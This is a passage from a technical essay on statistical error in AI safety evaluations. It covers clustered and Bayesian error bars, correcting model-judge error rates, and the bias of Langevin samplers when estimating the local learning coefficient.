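Miller recommends clustered standard errors, whose calculation adds the product of the two deviations from the mean for every pair of prompts in the same group. When the groups are the same size, this is nearly the same as averaging within each group and treating the group averages as the sample. Clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The increase was a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions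 in several languages, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. None of these is a safety test, but translated and reworded prompts are also common in safety work.

If each group has k prompts and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)ρ. If k is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 prompts give as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the standard error of the 1% is 0.74 points instead of 0.31. Grouping also raises the zero-failure bound. If all ten versions of a request always got the same result, 1,000 clean outputs would be equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the bound would be 3%, not 0.3%. The templates form groups too, so a test with only ten of them gives little evidence about how often the model would fail on a new template.

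With few groups, clustered standard errors are too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured that model because it was also used to generate the simulated data.

### Bayesian averages

A Bayesian evaluator reports a posterior for the failure rate. With a uniform prior on m, 10 failures in 1,000 outputs give a Beta(11, 991) posterior, whose parameters are the failures plus one and the clean outputs plus one. The last row of the interval table comes from this posterior.

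*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends a workshop paper by Longjohn and co-authors that gives each prompt its own posterior. After r failures in K outputs, a prompt with a Beta(a, b) prior has the posterior Beta(a + r, b + K − r). The evaluator draws a failure rate θ for each prompt from its posterior, averages the draws, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution for the average. The same draws give distributions for other statistics, such as the number of prompts above a threshold. On 27 questions from GAIA, a web-search test, a single run passed 63%, while the posterior from repeated runs was centred at 54%. On 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini, a single greedy run also gave too high a refusal rate, above the posterior's 95% interval.

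When failures are rare, a uniform prior on each prompt's failure rate θ can greatly inflate the estimated average. Suppose each of 100 prompts gets ten outputs and all 1,000 are clean. Every prompt then has the posterior Beta(1, 11), whose mean is 8.3%. The average over the 100 prompts has a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 10%, although the Clopper–Pearson upper end for 1,000 independent clean outputs is 0.37%. This happens because 100 independent uniform priors together imply near-certainty, before any data, that the average is about 50%, even though a uniform prior on one prompt is a mild assumption. A hierarchical model avoids the problem by estimating the prior from all the prompts together. Kher and colleagues leave such a model to future work, and their intervals describe only the prompts in the test.

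### Correcting for the judge's errors

All these intervals assume that the judge is right. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected success rate also provides a correction. With s for the judge's sensitivity (their TPR) and f for its false-positive rate, the expected share of flagged outputs is

$$q = sm + f(1-m) = f + (s-f)\,m,$$

and solving for m gives the corrected estimate

$$\hat m = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

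Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. To estimate s and f, people label a calibration set of outputs that the judge has also labelled.

The correction works well for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, and checked its judgments against 164 labelled pairs. The model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its false-positive rate was 0.032. If a judge with these error rates flagged 30% of outputs, the corrected rate would be 32%. If it flagged 3%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which means only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

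The corrected estimate needs a wider interval, because s and f are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance. If people have labelled n₀ harmless outputs and n₁ failures, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-m)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}+m^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right).$$

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. If m is small, the second term soon dominates, and only more human labels on harmless outputs can reduce it.

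*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the same uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. If the limit on m is 1%, s is 0.9 and f is 0.5%, a model exactly at the limit would have 1.40% of its outputs flagged. With 10,000 judged outputs and s and f known exactly, the cutoff for passing is 1.20% flagged if the test may wrongly pass such a model 5% of the time. If s and f are instead estimated from 100 labelled failures and 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, the cutoff drops to 0.98%. This lower cutoff is still approximate, because the estimate of f rests on about five false alarms.

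*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labels by estimating m, s and f together while keeping s and f within ranges that the labelled outputs support. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method let the judge's accuracy vary with its confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

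All of this assumes that s and f are the same in the calibration set and the test. The share of failures may differ between the two, as Lee and colleagues show, so an evaluator can include many failures in the calibration set to measure s well. But the judge must not change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation system at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded one of the system's judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the outputs.

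Using one calibration set for two different models is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for a judge that graded answers to biology questions and found 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09, barely better than chance, for answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by s − f, so a small mismatch in the error rates becomes a large error in the result. In one comparison, shared calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Labelling some outputs from each model takes more work, but it is the only way to find out whether sharing a calibration set is safe.

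### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose m is 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 outputs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The table compares this rare failure with a common one, using counts per million outputs.

| | m = 20% | m = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200,000 | 100 |
| Real failures flagged | 180,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | about 5,000 |
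| Share of flags that are false alarms | 2% | 98% |
| Corrected estimate if the evaluator thinks f is 0.4% | 20.1% | 0.12% |
| Corrected estimate if the evaluator thinks f is 0.6% | 19.9% | below zero |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f hardly affects the estimate of the common rate, but it makes the estimate of the rare one 12 times too high or negative. To estimate f to within 0.005 points, which is still half of m, people would have to label about 7.6 million harmless outputs. They would learn far more by labelling that many outputs for failures directly. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a less variable estimate than the same number of human labels without a judge. For rare failures, this happens only when f is smaller than m, or below about 0.7m if the judge's sensitivity is 90%.

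The judge can still save work if people read everything it flags. In the rare case, they would read about 5,090 outputs and find 90 real failures. The exact interval for caught failures per million is then about 72 to 111. The estimate no longer depends on f, and dividing by s accounts for the failures the judge missed.

Even this much reading was a problem at MagicSchool, where only 24 of 4,002 flags on a benchmark of 2,482 cases were real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to require clear violations, chose a judge model for each type of failure, and for most types counted a failure only if several runs of the judge all agreed. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were real failures.

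Stricter flagging can lower s, and s is hard to measure when real failures are scarce. The MagicSchool team wrote 570 blatant failures to test the new judges, which caught all of them. But each type of failure had only 12 to 79 cases, so the lower ends of the exact 95% intervals for s range from 73.5% to 95.4%. Subtle failures in real use could also be harder to catch than these blatant ones. If the judge in the rare case caught only half of real failures, the 90 that people confirmed would imply 180 per million, not 100. When the judge flags none of n outputs, the upper bound on m also depends on s. It is about 3/(sn), so if the judge catches only half of failures, the number of clean outputs needed for the same bound doubles from three million to six million.

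## When an average survives a sampler that gets the distribution wrong

Every error bar so far depends on the draws coming from the intended distribution. Researchers who sample a network's weights want draws from the posterior, but they can rarely count on getting them. A sampler that moves in finite steps for a finite time draws from a different distribution, and collecting more draws doesn't necessarily correct this. Some averages are still right, as the English-only evaluator's 1% was.

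### Two standards of accuracy

Let π be the intended distribution, μ the distribution the sampler draws from, and f the quantity to be averaged, such as the loss of a network with weights w. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to judge an approximate sampler. One is the error for a chosen f, |E_μ f − E_π f|, where E_μ and E_π are averages under μ and π, and the other is a distance between μ and π.

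A common choice of distance is the Wasserstein distance. If μ and π are two piles of sand of equal size, W₁(μ, π) is the average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other by the cheapest plan. The two standards are connected by

$$|\operatorname{E}_\mu f-\operatorname{E}_\pi f|\;\le\;\operatorname{Lip}(f)\cdot W_1(\mu,\pi),$$

where Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope of f anywhere. To see why this holds, pair each draw X from μ with a draw Y from π according to the cheapest plan. The values f(X) and f(Y) differ by at most Lip(f) times the distance between X and Y, and the average of that distance is W₁.

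A small W₁ limits the error for every f of moderate slope at once, so it guarantees much more than a small error for one f does. The bound can't be improved in general, since some functions reach it, but for a particular f it can be very loose. It uses the steepest slope anywhere, even if the sampler misplaces weights only in directions where f is flat. It also adds up all the errors, even if overestimates in one region cancel underestimates in another.

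W₂ is a version of W₁ that averages squared distances, and it is never smaller than W₁. Fearnhead and colleagues warn that W₂ changes with the units of measurement and that, for a fixed accuracy in each coordinate, it grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. If the sampler's distribution for each of a million independent weights is off by 0.01, W₂ is 10, but that value is a poor guide to the error in an average that depends on three of the weights.

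### A chain stuck in one of two wells

The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)², for a single weight w, has two equally deep wells, at w = −1 and w = 1. If the posterior density is proportional to e^(−20L), the density at w = 0, between the wells, is about two billionths of its value at the bottom of either well. A chain that takes small steps and starts in the right-hand well will therefore stay there for any practical length of run.

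| | Posterior | Chain stuck on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Mean position | 0 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the left well | 50% | 0% |

The mean loss is exactly right because the wells are mirror images, so averaging over one gives the same result as averaging over both. The distance W₁ is 0.99, and the error in the mean position is also 0.99, so the bound is as tight as possible for f(w) = w. The bound is useless for the loss because, even if w is confined to the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the loss has a steepest slope of 7.5, which allows an error of about 7.4 when the true error is zero.

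Suppose networks in the left well fail some safety test and networks in the right well pass it. The chain would estimate the posterior probability of failure as zero when it is one half, and we could not detect the error from the mean loss.

The agreement also depends on the symmetry. If the floor of the left well were 0.05 higher, that well would hold 27% of the probability and the true mean loss would be 0.039, but the chain would still give 0.026.

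### A step size that inflates the variance

The stuck chain misses a whole region. A sampler can also visit every region but in slightly wrong proportions, and in one simple case the error can be worked out exactly. Let the posterior for w be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/h, where h is the curvature of the loss hw²/2. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm moves a little downhill at each step and adds random noise:

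$$w' = w-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,hw+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi,$$

where ε is the step size and ξ is a standard normal draw. "Unadjusted" means that the algorithm leaves out the accept-or-reject test that would correct the errors of a finite step.

Once the chain has settled, its variance V must be the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − εh/2)²V + ε. Solving for V gives

$$V=\frac1h\cdot\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon h/4}.$$

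The mean of w is correct at every step size for which the chain is stable. The true mean loss is hV/2 with V = 1/h, which is ½, and the sampled mean loss is too high by

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon h/4}-1\right)=\frac{\varepsilon h}{8-2\varepsilon h}.$$

With εh = 0.2, the variance and the mean loss are both about 5% too high, but the same error distorts the tails of the distribution much more.

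| Quantity | True | Sampled | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 0 | 0 | none |
| Mean loss | 0.500 | 0.526 | +5% |
| Chance of being over 2 true standard deviations out | 4.6% | 5.1% | +13% |
| Over 4 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 9.7 in 100,000 | +53% |
| Over 6 | 2.0 in a billion | 5.0 in a billion | +152% |

Large networks need a cheaper step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of the data, which adds noise of its own. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) accordingly attributes the bias of fixed-step SGLD to both the finite step and the batches. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, solve the one-dimensional normal case exactly. If the estimated slope has variance s², the sampled variance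 becomes

$$V=\frac1h\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon s^2/4}{1-\varepsilon h/4}.$$

The mean is still exactly right whatever the noise, but the variance V can be very wrong. For data that fit the model, s²/h is roughly the dataset size divided by the batch size. With εh = 0.2 and batches of 1% of the data, V and the mean loss are both 6.3 times too large. Bringing the inflation back to 5% requires a step size a hundred times smaller.

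Vollmer and colleagues also bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps of size ε by a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε). The first term is the squared bias and the second is random variation. Larger steps explore faster but add bias, and a step size proportional to K^(−1/3) balances the two best. The typical error then also shrinks as K^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for an unbiased sampler.

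### When the average is safe to use

An average stays accurate if f does not vary in the directions in which the sampler errs. If f depends only on a few coordinates, the bound depends only on the distance between the two distributions of those coordinates. *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that this distance can stay small even when the distance between the full distributions grows. For normal distributions, and for some distributions in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, the bias in any K coordinates grows roughly as √K and hardly depends on the total number of coordinates. This helps explain why molecular simulations, some with billions of atoms, work with the same time step of a few femtoseconds whatever the size of the system. *A hierarchical entropy method for the delocalization of bias* (Lacker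 and Zhou, 2025) extends the result to variables with weak interactions, and *Delocalization of bias in unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and underdamped Langevin* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends it to two other widely used samplers.

These results don't justify using the same step size for a neural network. Most of them require a posterior with a single, well-rounded peak, and a network's weights interact densely. In a counterexample from the 2024 paper, each of 10,000 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 and a bias of 0.01, always in the same direction. Their sum divided by 100 also has a standard deviation of 1, but its bias is 1, so this simple combination is off by a full standard deviation even though each coordinate is nearly unbiased.

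Errors may also cancel when comparing two networks. Suppose network A has 100 independent weights and network B has 104, each with a normal posterior as above, so that the true mean losses are 50 and 52. If εh is 0.2 for every weight in both, the sampled values are 52.6 and 54.7. Both are about 5% too high, but the ranking is right and the gap is 2.1 instead of 2. If A's loss is twice as sharply curved, so that εh is 0.4 for its weights, A's sampled value is 55.6 and A wrongly ranks above B. Using the same sampler settings on both networks therefore doesn't guarantee the right ranking. The biases must differ by less than the true gap, and here the bias depends on curvature, which may differ between networks.

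In the last case, the average is still usable because the bias is small compared with the effect the researcher is looking for. If the mean loss rises from 50 to 80 during training, a 5% bias hardly matters, but if it rises from 50 to 51, the same bias could account for the whole change. Longer runs shrink the error bars but not the bias, so a researcher who relies on this condition needs an estimate of the bias as well as a standard error.

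### What does not carry over

Tail probabilities, variances, covariances and credible intervals (ranges that should hold a stated share of the posterior) each need to be checked separately. In the double well, the stuck chain's 95% interval covers 95% of one well, which is only 47.5% of the posterior. Covariances can be wrong even when every mean and variance is right. If two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum has variance 3.8, but a sampler that treats them as independent gives 2.

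Even a correct variance would not show that the sampler has the right distribution. In *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, Paulin and Whalley (2026) consider gradient noise that is usually zero but occasionally very large, with the spikes scaled to keep the noise variance fixed. Making the spikes rarer and larger also leaves the variance of the samples unchanged, so the mean of a quadratic loss stays the same. In their one-dimensional example, with a step size of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 2, the W₂ distance from the target is 0.12 if the noise is normal and approaches 0.46 as the spikes become very rare. They prove that the bias in W₂ is at most proportional to the step size if the fourth moment of the noise (the average of its fourth power) is bounded. If only the variance is bounded, they prove a weaker bound, proportional to the square root of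 the step size. Both results assume a single-peaked posterior.

Measurements on small models also show that means are easier to estimate than spreads. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient sampling methods via Gaussian convolution inequalities* (2026) compares three samplers on a nine-parameter model of an eye disease. The stochastic-gradient sampler's worst error in a posterior mean was 0.7% of a standard deviation, similar to the other two samplers' 0.4% and 1.0%. Its worst error in a standard deviation was 1.9%, compared with 0.5% and 0.9% for the others. These errors are small enough for most purposes, but the model is very different from a large network.

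Fearnhead and colleagues ran stochastic-gradient samplers on logistic regressions with 100 to 500 parameters and compared them with a long run of an established sampler. With a fixed number of steps, the posterior approximations got worse as the number of parameters grew, most of all for plain SGLD, but predictions on held-out data were still nearly as good as those from the long run. Predictive accuracy is an average over the posterior and evidently isn't very sensitive to these errors, so a sampler that predicts well may still give poor uncertainty estimates.

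Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026), in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, show that calibration error can barely change while the error in the covariance matrix grows. They fitted a 50-parameter linear regression to 5,000 simulated data points that broke the model's assumptions, and used the scatter of stochastic gradient descent as the uncertainty estimate. With a standard rule for the step size, raising the batch size from 16 points to 500 raised the calibration error only from 0.171 to 0.179, on a scale where 0 is perfect, but raised the covariance error from 67% to 98%. Their own rule, which accounts for the finite steps, kept the covariance error steadier but still large, at 66–67%. On Boston house-price data, the covariance error rose from 25% to 59% with the standard rule and from 34% to 35% with theirs.

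The target in these experiments was the covariance of the fitted parameters across fresh datasets. In the simulated regression, the exact posterior missed it by 94% because the model was wrong, so fixing the sampler would not have fixed the intervals. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) recommends testing coverage directly, since intervals from approximate posteriors can stay miscalibrated however much data there is. One way is to simulate data from known parameters, as Bowyer and colleagues did.

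### Checks on the sampler

The easiest check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare the statistic across them. In the double well, chains on opposite sides give the same mean loss but completely different positions. The researcher can then report the loss, with a warning, but not the position. Four chains with random starts still have a one-in-eight chance of all landing in the same well. If all four start from the same trained network, as is common, they will almost certainly agree, and their agreement is no evidence about other wells.

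Changing the step size tests for a different fault. In the normal example, halving εh from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the mean loss from 0.526 to 0.513. Because the bias is nearly proportional to the step, doubling the second figure and subtracting the first gives 0.499, close to the true 0.5. The two runs differ by only 0.013, though, and getting the standard error down to 0.003 takes about a million steps at the smaller size. The same test is worth running on the batch size. Neither change would free the chain in the double well, which stays stuck at any small step.

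*Practical and Scalable Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Without the Metropolis Test* (Robnik, Cohn-Gordon and Seljak, 2024) automates the choice of step size for a related family of samplers. The user sets the tolerable bias, and the method finds a suitable step size from the energy error, which is the drift in a quantity that exact dynamics would conserve. The analysis is rigorous for normal distributions and numerical for a few others.

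Effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same random error as the chain's correlated ones. It is easy to misread, because it measures chance error around the sampler's own average and ignores bias. For 10,000 steps of the normal example:

| εh | Effective sample size for the mean of w | Sampled variance ÷ true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 526 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1.33 |
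| 2 | 10,000 | 2 |

At εh = 2 every draw is independent of the one before, so the autocorrelation is ideal, but the variance is double what it should be. Fearnhead and colleagues warn against tuning such samplers by autocorrelation for this reason. They suggest using the kernel Stein discrepancy instead, which compares the draws with the slope of the target's log density. It can detect an inflated variance, but it can miss the double-well error because the slopes inside one well are the same whether or not another well exists.

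Effective sample size is still worth computing, separately for the centre and the tail, because a chain long enough to estimate the mean can be far too short to estimate anything in the tail. An effective sample size of 526 gives the mean of w to within about 4% of a standard deviation. An event with a probability of 1% would occur about five times in 526 independent draws, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative error of about 45%. The event four standard deviations out would occur less than once on average in all 10,000 steps.

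The most direct check is to run the sampler on a problem with a known answer, as Hitchcock and Hoogland did when they compared estimates of the local learning coefficient with theory on a set of networks. If the estimates match the known answer, that is evidence that the sampler gets that statistic right at those settings on similar networks. To check a variance or a tail probability from the same sampler, a researcher needs a known answer for that quantity too.

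## The local learning coefficient: a usable number from a sampler without guarantees

The local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of network complexity mentioned earlier, is a good test of whether an average is still usable when its sampler may be unreliable. It is of interest for safety mostly when tracked during training. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes how the estimated LLC jumps when new internal structure forms in a network. Developers could use these jumps to decide when to look more closely at what the network has learned.

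### Counting the nearly optimal weights

Suppose training has ended at weights w₀, a minimum of the loss L. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most L(w₀) + ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, by how fast this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

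Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying where the good weights are then takes λ more bits, so a lower λ means a simpler network.

At an ordinary minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. For L = w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. With d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 whatever the network has learned. A degenerate minimum is flatter than a parabola in at least one direction, which makes λ smaller. Lau and colleagues give the example L = w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/4. Halving the tolerance removes half of the disc but only 16% of the region around this degenerate minimum.

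Neural networks have many flat directions. If a unit never activates, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. Counting weights therefore overstates a network's complexity, often by a lot.

### From a volume to an average loss

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions is hopeless, but λ can also be read off an average. Take m = 1 and sample weights with density proportional to e^(−tL), where t is a large number. The volume of weights with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampler visits them with relative frequency e^(−tε). The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, and multiplying the mean by t gives λ. With t = nβ, this is the estimator:

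$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\operatorname{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w_0)\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

L_n is the loss on n training examples, used in place of the loss on all possible data. The factor β flattens the posterior, so the sampler covers a wider region and the quirks of the training set matter less. Sumio Watanabe proved in 2013 that, under technical conditions, an estimator of this form is correct on average as n goes to infinity.

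Lau and colleagues turn the formula into a procedure for large networks:

1. Start the chain at the trained weights w₀.
2. Add a restraining prior, a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖² that pulls the chain back towards w₀.
3. Run SGLD on small batches of the training data.
4. Discard the early steps (the burn-in), when the chain is still spreading out.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps.
6. Subtract the loss at w₀ and multiply by nβ.

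The LLC describes only the region around w₀, so it would not matter here that the chain stuck in one of two wells never visits the other.

With n = 100,000, log n is about 11.5 and nβ is about 8,686. If the average loss along the chain is 0.01 above the loss at w₀, the estimate is about 87. An error of 0.001 in either loss moves the estimate by about 8.7, or 10%, which is a good reason to compute the loss at w₀ on the whole training set instead of one batch.

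Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows how much a poor baseline can distort the estimate. In a toy model with one weight, loss w² and nβ = 10,000, the true λ is 0.5, and the exact baseline gave an estimate of 0.53. Cai then added noise to the losses and used the lowest loss on the path as the baseline. The lowest of many noisy values is too low, here by about 0.001, which raised the estimate to 11.0.

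The 0.53 also includes a 5% bias from the finite step size. The same bias appeared in the previous section's normal example, where the true mean loss of 0.5 was the LLC of a one-weight model.

### Why the convergence theorems do not apply

The usual theorems about Langevin samplers assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Degenerate losses often break this assumption. With L = w⁴, a target density proportional to e^(−L) and a step size of 0.01, a step without noise moves w to w − 0.02w³. From w = 5, the chain moves toward the minimum, to 2.5. From w = 20, it jumps to −140 and then to about 55,000. From any start more than 10 from the minimum, each step overshoots by more than the last.

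Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this problem affects deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence with nothing nonlinear in between. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the slope grows too fast when N exceeds 1. They also cite a 2011 theorem that the unadjusted Langevin algorithm diverges whenever the slope grows faster than linearly.

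These results concern convergence to the whole posterior. In the example, a chain that starts at zero will practically never reach 10, where the target density is e^(−10,000) times its peak, so a run of ordinary length may give a good local average, though no theorem guarantees this. Even Watanabe's result does not strictly apply, because it assumes a bounded region of weights, and the restraining prior only makes the chain less likely to leave. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

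*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) begins to develop the theory by describing how a Langevin sampler with small steps drifts along a connected set of minima towards the more degenerate parts. A long chain could therefore measure a different point from the one where it started. The theory requires smooth (analytic) activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU.

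### Testing samplers on networks with a known answer

Few networks have a known LLC to test a sampler against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials in two weights.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) took an early alternative approach, comparing SGLD with a Langevin sampler that uses an accept-or-reject test to correct for finite steps. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, the two samplers gave nearly the same LLC for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. This is evidence that small batches and finite steps caused little error. But both samplers used the same starting point and step size, so they could have given the same wrong value if neither had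 moved far enough.

Deep linear networks offer a better test at scale. Each network multiplies its input by a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. Many sets of weights give the same product, so the minima are highly degenerate. A formula published by Miki Aoyagi in 2024 gives the lowest LLC among all the optimal weights. For ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a target matrix of rank 500, that LLC is 443,750. A non-degenerate minimum with the same ten million weights would have an LLC of five million.

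Lau and colleagues, and Furman and Lau, compared their estimates at randomly generated solutions with this lowest value, but the true LLC at those solutions could have been higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed solutions whose LLC they could calculate. They tested the most degenerate ones, which they call "special" points, in networks of four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights. Their "generic" points are less degenerate on average. Calculating the exact LLC at these points requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 weights.

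Five samplers each ran for 50,000 steps, with the first 90% discarded, on a million training examples. One was plain SGLD. Two adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and AdamSGLD also smooths the gradient over time. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the chain momentum. The main measure was the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs at those step sizes broke down numerically. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better combined low average error with low scatter. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000.

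The researchers also counted how often the estimates put a pair of networks in the right order. Here too the adaptive samplers did better on the larger networks, and they ordered networks correctly even at some step sizes too small for accurate values. This is probably because a chain with very small steps has not finished spreading out, which makes every estimate too low without changing the order. The test of ordering was fairly easy because the LLC grows roughly with the square of the network's width. Widths in the smallest class ran from 50 to 500, so true values could differ a hundredfold, while two checkpoints of one network may differ by a few percent.

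Accuracy also depended on the type of minimum. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic points but underestimated at special ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated at generic points and, at most, slightly overestimated at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The two momentum samplers did best overall on these small networks, but nobody can yet check whether that holds for generic points in large networks.

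Suppose a network moves from a generic point to a special one during training. Plain SGLD then underestimates the LLC at the special point, and an adaptive sampler overestimates it at the generic point, so both exaggerate the fall in the LLC. Either could also show a fall when the true LLC stayed the same.

### Choosing settings without a known answer

A real network has no known true value to tune the sampler against, but the step size still has to suit the network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 in five experiments. Reusing settings from another network can make the estimate much less reliable. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a search over 25 combinations of settings led to an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network, while settings carried over from a network with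 a different activation function gave 157 ± 57. Comparing chains revealed the problem, because the carried-over settings scored 1.30 on a statistic that should be close to 1 when chains agree.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are easy to see. When its step size is too large, the loss spikes sharply and the estimate is often far above d/2, the upper bound on the true LLC. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without these warning signs.

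They saw a similar contrast in a small transformer with four attention layers, trained on ordinary text. They tracked the LLC of one attention head over training at four step sizes. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves and returned invalid numbers when the step was too large. Plain SGLD gave plausible curves that disagreed with each other, with no obvious warning. The true LLC of this head is unknown, so the experiment tests consistency rather than accuracy, but it still shows that one smooth curve from plain SGLD is weak evidence.

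### What a perfect sampler would return

The LLC describes a limit of infinite data and vanishing tolerance. An estimate uses a finite nβ, so even perfect samples can give a different number. Consider L = u²v², the loss of a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer and a target of zero. Its minima form two crossing lines, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the crossing. Cai calculates that exact sampling near the crossing, with nβ = 10,000 and a restraining prior of width 2, gives 0.43 instead of 0.5. The gap shrinks only with the logarithm of nβ. Getting within 0.01 of the true value would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹, according to Cai's formula for a prior centred on the crossing.

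*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on singular learning theory (the theory behind the LLC), argues that the gap is too large to ignore for real networks. The theory fixes the number of weights and lets the data grow without limit. Real networks have so many weights that the amount of data needed to approach that limit could be astronomical. The theory also requires the degeneracy to be exact. A slight imperfection in the network's fit to its task turns most degenerate minima into ordinary ones, and the true LLC then returns to roughly d/2.

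A one-weight example makes the second objection concrete. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. Add 0.001w², and the minimum becomes ordinary, with λ = 1/2. A perfect sampler would hardly notice at first:

| Training examples | nβ | Estimate for w⁴ + 0.001w² |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8,686 | 0.27 |
| 17 million | 1 million | 0.37 |
| 2 billion | 100 million | 0.49 |

With 100,000 examples, the estimate is close to the LLC of the wrong loss. It is arguably the more useful number, because the extra term makes almost no difference to the network's behavior at that resolution. But it is not an estimate of λ as defined, and the essay instead calls it a heat capacity, the name physicists would give to a quantity measured at a finite temperature (here 1/nβ).

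The essay's main example is a matrix that a network is trained to write as a product of two smaller ones. If some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are large, the theory's prediction is correct. In trained networks, singular values often fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no gap between large and small. According to the essay, treating the small ones as zero then gives the wrong answer even to a first approximation. The essay leaves the detailed calculation for later.

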